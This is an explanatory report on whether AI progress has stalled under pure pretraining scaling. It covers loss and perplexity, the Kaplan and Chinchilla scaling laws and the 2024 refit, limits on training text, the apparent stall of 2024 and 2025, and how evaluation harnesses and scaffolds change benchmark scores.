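# Has AI Progress Plateaued Under Pure Scaling, and How Does the Evaluation Harness Change Benchmark Scores?

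## What scaling, a plateau and a harness are

Scaling means improving a language model by training it with more computing power, on more text and with more adjustable numbers inside it. For about a decade it was the main source of progress in artificial intelligence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Researchers now disagree about whether it still yields worthwhile gains, and both sides usually cite benchmark scores, which are results on standard tests. These scores depend on both the model and the harness, which is the software and settings used to give the model the test and grade its answers.

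### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token. Tokens are the units that software splits text into before the model processes it, and each may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. When the model gives a low probability to the token that came next in the training text, the training algorithm changes the parameters slightly to raise that probability.

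Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Developers have the model predict one token after another in a very large body of text and code, called the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant. Developers train the base model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

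Engineers count the work of training in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A standard approximation for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The derivation in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of analysing scaling, explains the six. Each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which makes two plus four.

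The formula gives about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, reports that figure, and its other estimates show that very different models can take nearly the same compute to train. An 8-billion-parameter model that the company DatologyAI trained on 1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with an eighth of the parameters and nine times the tokens, took 5.4 × 10²² FLOP.

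Pure scaling means raising the number of model parameters (N), the amount of training data (D) and therefore the training compute (C) while the method stays the same. If researchers find cleaner data or a better network design and reach the same quality with less compute, pretraining has improved, but not through pure scaling.

### Loss and perplexity

To see how well pretraining is working, developers test the model on held-out text, meaning text that they kept out of its training data. The measure is loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives the four tokens these invented probabilities:

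| Token | Text before it | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | (start of text) | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| really | I | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| like | I really | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| chocolate | I really like | 0.04 | 3.219 |

The four logarithms add up to 9.21 and average 2.30, which is the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 10. On this sentence the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. If a better model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.16 and the other three probabilities stay the same, the loss falls to 1.96 and the perplexity to about 7.1. Certainty about every token would mean a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no model can reach those values on real text, because the writer could have continued differently.

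Developers also call the loss log-perplexity, since loss and perplexity each determine the other. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) uses this term and reports that log-perplexity on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. Such figures mean little outside their own test set, because some texts are easier to predict than others. The unit also varies, and IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, which describes collecting published test results into one database, reports perplexity scores per token, per word and per byte.

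Loss also doesn't reflect one large source of improvement. Developers can train a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more inference compute (the compute a finished model uses to answer). OpenAI notes that this chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capabilities but does not reduce perplexity.

### Four meanings of "plateau"

People who argue over whether scaling has plateaued often have different claims in mind. The philosopher Toby Ord separates three claims about pretraining, and people often mix these with a broader claim about AI progress in general.

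- The scaling law has broken. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. It has broken if larger models persistently end up with a higher loss than it predicts. A curve that merely flattens is no sign of this, since the formula itself predicts a smaller gain from each further tenfold increase.
- Labs have stopped increasing pretraining compute. The evidence for this lies in the size of their training runs, whatever the loss does.
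- Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute has become less useful in practice. What counts here is how much more people can do with the resulting model.
- AI progress as a whole has slowed. This takes in everything that makes systems more capable, including post-training, inference compute and better software around the model.

In early 2026, Ord thought that the scaling laws might well hold, but that the yearly growth of pretraining compute and the practical value of each tenfold increase had both declined.

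Any of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. For example, labs might stop enlarging their training runs because very large models cost too much to serve to customers. The scaling law may still hold, another tenfold increase might have been as useful as the last one, and capabilities can keep rising through post-training. Alternatively, labs might keep spending and the loss might fall as the formula predicts, but after developers have already used the books and the best of the web. The extra data would then consist largely of forum comments, and a model that predicts those better may be hardly more useful, even as reinforcement learning keeps overall progress going.

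OpenAI gives a reason why a scaling law could break without a drop in usefulness. Text is inherently somewhat unpredictable, so loss has a floor, though nobody knows how high it is. OpenAI expects smaller gains in perplexity near that floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If that is right, a model could miss its predicted loss and still improve on its predecessor as much as earlier models did on theirs. This is a conjecture about models that do not exist yet, but it is enough to show that the two claims are separate.

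Overall progress could also slow with no change in what pretraining delivers, if gains from other sources stopped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

### Benchmark, harness and scaffold

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The terms for the software around it are much less settled. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces "harness" from the gear worn by a draught horse to software testing, where it means the scripts that run a piece of code under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers then adopted the word for the suite that runs a model through standard tasks and measures the result. It now also means the layer that lets a model act by running it in a loop and connecting it to tools.

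"Scaffold" adds to the confusion. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) began with one author's complaint that the explanations he heard at a research conference differed. It describes two usages. In the narrow one, the scaffold is what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and the harness is the program that calls the model and carries out its requests. In the broad one, the harness is everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms and uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that runs and grades the tests. No standard settles these definitions. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still asking, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which terms the field should standardise.

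In this report, "harness" means everything around the model in a test, including the prompts, settings, scaffold, limits, environment and grader. "Scaffold" means the part of the harness that turns a model into an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. It consists of the agent's tools, action loop, memory handling and stopping rule. A plain question-and-answer test therefore has a harness but no scaffold. Anthropic calls its programming tool, Claude Code, a harness in its documentation, but here it counts as a scaffold.

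### One test item from prompt to score

Suppose a benchmark includes a multiple-choice question about which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, with the options (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon and (D) carbon dioxide. The benchmark contains the question, the options and the correct answer, B. The harness reads these and builds a prompt, perhaps adding a few solved examples or an instruction to finish with "Answer:" and a letter. It also fixes settings such as the maximum length of the reply and the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. IBM Research reports that model providers disclosed important settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time, so readers of a published score can rarely check these choices.

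The model then receives the prompt and returns some text, such as "Nitrogen accounts for about 78% of the air, so B is correct." The answer is right, but the harness still has to find it in the sentence, and many harnesses do this by searching for a fixed pattern. A search for "Answer:" followed by a letter finds nothing here, so the harness records a zero. A more tolerant search finds the B, which matches the key, and the harness records a one.

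Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of a company that ranks models, prescribes this kind of pattern matching for multiple-choice tests, and the same prompting strategy and temperature settings for every model. Its stated aim is to avoid penalising answers that follow the instructions in the prompt. The last step is to average the ones and zeros over all the questions. Artificial Analysis counts a single attempt at each question. A harness that allowed five attempts and kept the best would usually give the same model a higher score.

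Testing an agent involves more steps. In SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, each task is a real problem report from a public software project. The scaffold gives the model the report and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the next prompt. This repeats until the model signals that it is finished or reaches a limit. The scaffold also has to handle malformed commands and shorten the history when it grows too long. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) classify every step in this sequence except the model's own output as a harness decision. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, leaves agent tests out of its guidance on automated evaluations because scaffold design and the test environment raise separate methodological questions.

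When the agent stops, the grader runs the project's test suite. The task counts as solved only if the repair makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. The result depends on the final state of the software, whatever the agent reported. Anthropic makes the same distinction using the example of a booking agent. If the agent says a booking succeeded, the grader should check the database for the reservation.

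### Where the two questions meet

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, so it can rise while the model stays the same. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at the company then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that randomness made some results impossible to reproduce exactly. After the test was repaired and the model was given a less constrained scaffold, it scored 95% with no further training. Anthropic reports only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from each change.

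A score can also stay flat while the model improves. When models already solve nearly every task in a benchmark, only the hardest and the defective ones remain, so a large advance in capability raises the score by only a point or two. Researchers call this saturation. A harness can also hide an advance on an unsaturated test. If the pattern search misses a correct answer, or a step limit cuts off a nearly complete repair, a better model scores the same zero as a worse one. Anyone who uses benchmark scores to argue that scaling has or has not plateaued therefore has to show that the harness stayed the same and that scores still had room to rise.

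## Why each tenfold increase in training compute buys less

Pretraining loss is the simplest place to look for a plateau, because measuring it requires no scaffold, answer format or grader. As scaling laws predict, the loss falls by less with each tenfold increase in training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues already noted in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that their power laws imply diminishing returns.

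### How Kaplan and Chinchilla came to disagree

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The loss followed a power law in model size, which means that each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by the same proportion, about 5%, as long as there was enough data. At that rate, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. The law became influential despite these small returns because it held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could use cheap small models to predict the loss of an expensive large one.

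Kaplan's team also advised that developers with ten times the compute should make their model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and used several methods to estimate the best balance between model size and training data. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Small models had too little capacity and large ones saw too little text, so an intermediate size had the lowest loss. All the methods suggested that size and data should grow about equally, or roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the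 compute.

To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. Its loss was also lower on every part of the Pile, a large text collection, although they warn that a model trained on more text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages.

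Later work traced the disagreement to details that mattered mainly in small models. The best model size grows as a power of compute. Kaplan's team put the exponent at 0.88 before a correction and 0.73 after it, while Hoffmann's team put it at about 0.5. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) followed Kaplan's uncorrected procedure and got 0.84 on one dataset. Counting the arithmetic in the network's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, an opening phase in which the training algorithm makes smaller corrections, then lowered it to 0.60, and tuning settings for each model size brought it to 0.50. Hoffmann's team had suspected that the disagreement came from the schedule by which corrections shrink later in training, but matching that schedule to each run only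 lowered the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the gap to embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the network can process. Kaplan's team excluded these parameters, which are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a tiny one. When Pearce and Song removed them from the Chinchilla formula and restricted it to Kaplan's model sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

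### The Chinchilla formula and a worked example

Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively, at rates set by the exponents α and β. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

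For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.0835 and the data term 0.1632. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of 1.937. Now suppose that a developer multiplies the compute by ten, and then by ten again, each time splitting the increase evenly between size and data:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
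|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.865 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.814 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072 and the second by 0.051. The second uses ten times as much additional compute, so each FLOP it adds lowers the loss by only about a fourteenth as much. The loss above the floor still shrinks by about 29% both times. The last two rows lie far beyond the 16-billion-parameter models used to fit the law, so they are more useful for showing its shape than for predicting the loss of any real model.

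### The 2024 correction

The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated them at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They didn't have Hoffmann's raw data, so they recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published graph. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got different constants:

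| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Loss at the three budgets above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.937, 1.865, 1.814 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 | 1.974, 1.921, 1.886 |

Hoffmann's paper contained two errors. It rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped before it found the best values, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed.

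The refit formula implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla and the results of Hoffmann's other two methods. The published formula had implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). In the refit, the exponents α and β are nearly equal, so that power is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes as compute grows.

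The refit also lowers the estimate of how much improvement is left. At Chinchilla's own size, the published and corrected constants give losses within 0.04 of each other, but the published constants put the loss 0.247 above the floor and the corrected ones only 0.157. Some of the loss that more data had seemed able to remove is now part of the floor. Under the corrected constants, the gains still shrink from 0.053 for the first tenfold increase in compute to 0.035 for the second, because each increase removes about 34% of the remaining loss above the floor.

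### A floor that nobody can see

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the loss floor into a part that more context would remove and a part that would remain whatever the context. As an example of the first part, a model might be able to complete "My sister's name is" if its context included an earlier letter that gave the name. Adding parameters or training data reduces neither part.

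Researchers can't measure the floor directly. Estimates of the entropy of natural language, meaning its average unpredictability, converge extremely slowly as the text gets longer (*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, 2026). Most estimates therefore come from extending a fitted curve. Kaplan's team left the floor out of their formulas but knew that their trends had to level off. They guessed that this would happen at or before a loss of about 1.7, at around 10²⁴ FLOP, but warned that these numbers were highly uncertain. Their 1.7 is close to Hoffmann's 1.69, but this confirms little because the teams used different text and tokens. On C4, another collection of web text, Hoffmann's formula has a floor of about 1.87, based on the constants in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023).

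*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of the floor on loss, 0.593 bits per byte, extrapolated from public models. Measuring loss per byte makes it possible to compare models that use different tokens. The best of those public models, Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 0.638. If the estimate is right, further scaling could lower loss on this test by at most about 7% from that level.

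Near the floor, the loss curve looks like a plateau on an ordinary chart even if the power law still holds. With Hoffmann's published constants, a fifth tenfold increase beyond Chinchilla would lower the total loss by only 1%, from 1.752 to 1.734, but the part above the floor would fall from 0.062 to 0.044, again by 29%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual way to show this, which is to subtract the floor from the loss and plot the remainder against compute on logarithmic axes. A power law then appears as a straight line whose slope is its exponent.

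But the subtraction needs a value for the floor. If the assumed value is too low, the line bends even though the law holds, and if it is too high, the line bends the other way. The choice also affects the apparent rate of improvement. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) reports that lowering the assumed floor made every fitted exponent smaller in experiments with models trained on text and images.

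A scaling law without a floor can make an ordinary result look disappointing. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted laws to five small Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and used those laws to forecast the performance of larger models. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Anyone who trusted that forecast would have concluded that scaling had plateaued below 12 billion parameters. Adding a floor cut the forecasting error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 22% to 6%, and from 22% to 10% for models trained on data with duplicates removed.

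### What a real break would look like

To show that a scaling law has broken, researchers would need to fit it to a series of smaller models, forecast the loss of a much larger one with a margin of error, and then train that model with the same method and mix of data. If its loss on the same held-out text came out above the margin, they would check for bugs and repeat the run with a different random starting point. One miss could still be an accident, but a gap that keeps widening as models get larger would be convincing. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends watching for such trends in the errors, since they reveal a change in the curve's slope or floor. It also warns that changes in the data or the training settings can alter the curve.

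By this standard, a large model that disappoints its users shows nothing about the law unless its developer publishes the loss and the forecast. Marin, an open research project, published both for its Delphi models. Before training the largest, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, it predicted the final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run. That is good evidence against a break in the law up to 10²³ FLOP, but Chinchilla had used about six times as much compute four years earlier, so the result can't settle whether the law holds for today's largest models.

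The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the formula used. *Meta Models* (2026) compared forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. Marin's own forecast missed by an average of 0.018, while a standard Chinchilla fit to the smaller runs missed by 0.149. The losses were predictable, but the Chinchilla formula predicted them poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reanalyzed Hoffmann's data and found that the Chinchilla formula describes all the runs well, but predicts larger runs from smaller ones less accurately as the gap in compute grows. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which size and data interact, as they did in Kaplan's version. In one test on a reduced set of runs, it cut the error on the most distant runs to about a sixth.

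Hoffmann's team had seen a hint of this problem. Their best results curved slightly as compute grew, so projections from very small models differed from those based on larger ones. They left this for future work. A wrong prediction from the Chinchilla formula alone is therefore weak evidence of a break in the trend. The evidence would be much stronger if several well-tested formulas were all wrong in the same direction.

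### How much text is left

A shortage of new text could cause a real bend. The Chinchilla formula assumes that developers can find more tokens when they want them, and Hoffmann's team fitted it to training runs that made less than one full pass through their data.

Epoch AI has twice estimated when developers will run out of text to train on. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that they would use up high-quality language data before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, and projected that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text. Fortune (2024) attributes the later date partly to techniques that make better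 use of existing data, including training on the same sources several times.

This appears to be Epoch's latest projection, so the window has opened but has six years left. The estimate covers only public text, so private documents could add to it. New writing won't add much. According to Epoch's director, quoted by Semafor in 2024, internet data was growing by about 7% a year, while the amount used to train AI was tripling. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If datasets kept tripling each year from there, they would pass 300 trillion in about two years.

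In the worked example, each tenfold increase in compute requires 3.2 times as many tokens. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion, the fourth increase requires 140 trillion and the fifth 443 trillion, more than the whole stock. So a developer who kept to about 20 tokens per parameter would run out of tokens at roughly 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### Small models trained for longer

Most developers don't keep to that ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists about 1,875 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3 8B, and the figures for Qwen3-8B give about 4,500. As the paper stresses, a ratio of 20 is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company also pays for every answer the finished model gives, and a smaller model is cheaper to run.

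With Chinchilla's compute, a developer could train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens, nearly nine times as much text as Chinchilla used. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.02 instead of 1.97, if it holds that far from the ratios it was fitted to. That difference is about as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, but the smaller model costs about a ninth as much to run. Training a smaller model on more text in this way is called overtraining, and it is why the supply of text could run out sooner than the compute-optimal calculation suggests.

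### Repeated text

Developers can also go through the same text more than once. Each full pass is an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended the Chinchilla formula to cover this, and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) sums up their approach. They replace the number of tokens D with an effective number D′, in which repeated tokens count for less than new ones:

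D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Suppose, for illustration, that R* is 15. Four passes over the text are then worth 3.7 times the unique data, nearly as good as new text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times the unique data, and 64 passes are worth 15.8 times. The total can never exceed 16 times, no matter how many passes are added. Since every pass uses the same amount of compute, nearly all the compute spent on late passes is wasted.

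Under this formula, repeating text eventually stops helping but never does harm. In practice, repetition can cause overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 study based on about 2,000 runs, examined how to train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. With a standard method, too many passes over the text or too many parameters eventually raised the loss. Stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising, removed this problem for larger models, and the loss then fell steadily as they grew. This is encouraging, but the study started from only 200 million tokens of web text.

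*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses a formula in which the value of repeated data can vary with the size of the model and the amount of data. Although fitted only to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, the formula also predicted the loss of models with up to 600 million parameters trained for up to 64 epochs. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so it would be risky to infer from them how many epochs a model with hundreds of billions of parameters could use.

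### Synthetic text

Text written by models could add to the supply. Villalobos and colleagues list it as one way progress could continue once human text runs short, along with learning from fields that have more data and learning more from each token. The simplest kind of synthetic text is a paraphrase, where a model rewrites an existing document in different words. Training on the paraphrase repeats the content without repeating the same sequence of tokens.

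*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* tested training on paraphrases as well as on repeated text. At any given loss on held-out text, models trained on paraphrases did about as well on benchmarks as models trained on repeated originals. This suggests that a lower loss obtained with paraphrases is a real improvement, at least in small models. But a faithful paraphrase adds no facts to its source, so this result is better evidence that paraphrases can extend the existing supply of text than that they can replace it.

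Synthetic text can also make loss figures misleading. Models often write more predictably than people do, so adding model output to the held-out text would probably lower the loss even if the model had not improved. A fair comparison would use the same human-written held-out text for every model.

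## The apparent stall of 2024 and 2025

By November 2024, GPT-4 was more than 18 months old, and no company had released a much larger model that was clearly better. That month Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were seeing diminishing returns from their costly new models. Scaling laws predict diminishing returns, so the reports would be evidence of a stall only if the models had performed worse than those laws predict, and not just worse than the companies had hoped.

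### The models that disappointed

Bloomberg's report on OpenAI and Google, republished by NDTV, relied on unnamed sources. Two of them said that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had not reached the performance the company wanted. It did poorly on coding questions that its training had not covered, and they saw it as a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. Three people said that the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. OpenAI declined to comment, and Google DeepMind said it was pleased with Gemini's progress. The report includes no loss, forecast or benchmark score for either model, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the models were weak or the expectations too high.

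There is more public evidence about Anthropic. In June 2024 it promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its new series, later that year. By October it had removed the promise from its website. A spokesperson called this a marketing decision, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic still planned to release the model but wouldn't commit to a date. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that the finished model beat its predecessor on tests, but by less than its size and cost warranted.

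SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, disputed this in December. According to its account, quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Opus improved as expected with scale. SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic then kept the model in-house to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and help score its answers. The two accounts differ only on why Anthropic held the model back after training it.

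OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI's launch video showed only small gains over GPT-4o and worse results than o3-mini, a reasoning model about 50 times cheaper. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's. About six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model.

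Other very large models also failed to stand out. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly beat the best models from rival labs, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, had more pretraining data than any earlier model yet was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". These comparisons are between companies that differ in their methods as well as in the size of their models.

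OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Each full generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. The exact figures are uncertain and cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was about $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to reach $9 billion in 2025. So the company had probably stopped enlarging its training runs for a time, but it had not cut back on compute.

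### Why the labs held back

The disappointment with GPT-4.5 doesn't necessarily show that extra pretraining had become less useful. Disappointed users often compared the release with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but that leap took roughly 100 times the compute, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 took only about ten times. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain, GPT-4.5 should have been half as large a step. OpenAI had also released GPT-4o and its first reasoning models in between, so people judged GPT-4.5 against two years of improvements that owed little to larger pretraining runs.

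The blog post on GPT-4.5 tries to isolate the effect of pretraining. Over eight months in 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta's methods probably changed little in that time, so the differences between the models should mostly reflect compute. tmychow fitted a curve relating compute to benchmark scores and extended it to GPT-4.5, which came out on or above the trend. This is only weak evidence against a sudden collapse in returns, because OpenAI's methods differ from Meta's, and a reader of the post objected that post-training had become more effective and perhaps more focused on the tests. Without access to the base models, nobody outside the companies can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

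A shortage of chips would explain why nobody attempted the next hundredfold step. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, at the start of 2025. He estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them and probably more. A run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need about 800,000, even with newer chips that are three times as good. This estimate is higher partly because the run would be about twice as large as the one he considered. OpenAI would have struggled to spare either number, because it also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

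OpenAI has confirmed part of this. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute even for GPT-4.5, so the company had to spread the training over several. But a shortage of chips can't explain why GPT-4.5 disappointed once OpenAI had trained it. The shortage also doesn't explain, by itself, why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already managed to build.

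The low price of reasoning training explains GPT-5 better than falling returns to pretraining do. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason at length, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pretraining would cost the lab another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million. The lab would choose post-training even if the returns to pretraining hadn't changed.

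Epoch AI's explanation for why OpenAI didn't apply the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 is that it lacked the time. Reasoning training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. This is a plausible inference about OpenAI's motives, but it comes from outside the company.

Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer, also blamed the pause on reasoning. Pretraining "isn't dead", he wrote, and was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". He knew the company's results, but he was also defending a strategy he had helped to lead. His explanation implies that the pause would be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a lab that started with post-training at 1% of its pretraining compute would use equal amounts for both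 after eight months, and could no longer improve its models with comparatively little extra compute. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Finally, labs may have trained large models mainly to transfer their abilities to smaller ones, a process called distillation. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a smaller model could gain most of a large model's abilities, Anthropic had little reason to sell the large one. This fits SemiAnalysis's account of Claude 3.5 Opus. Understanding AI objects that a lab with a dramatically better model would have sold it anyway, at a higher price. OpenAI had just announced a $200-a-month subscription, so it evidently believed some customers would pay a premium. The release of GPT-4.5 later supported the objection. OpenAI sold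 it at a very high price and soon decided to withdraw it, which suggests that the improvement wasn't worth the price to most customers.

Serving costs are a weaker explanation for GPT-5. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it into one that was cheap to run. Distillation also makes the compute estimates harder to interpret. If a larger model generated some of a smaller one's training data, it isn't clear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

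The chip shortage and the low price of reasoning training can therefore explain most of what the labs did, even if the scaling law held. Pretraining may still have become less valuable in practice. GPT-4.5, for example, may have been exactly as good as the trend predicted and still not worth the money.

### The sceptics and the replies

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made the best-known case for moving on from pure scaling. In November 2025 he divided the field's recent history into a period of research, which lasted from 2012 until 2020, and a period of scaling in the five years after that. He argued that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they cope far less well with situations unlike those in their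 training, and he considers this a fundamental weakness.

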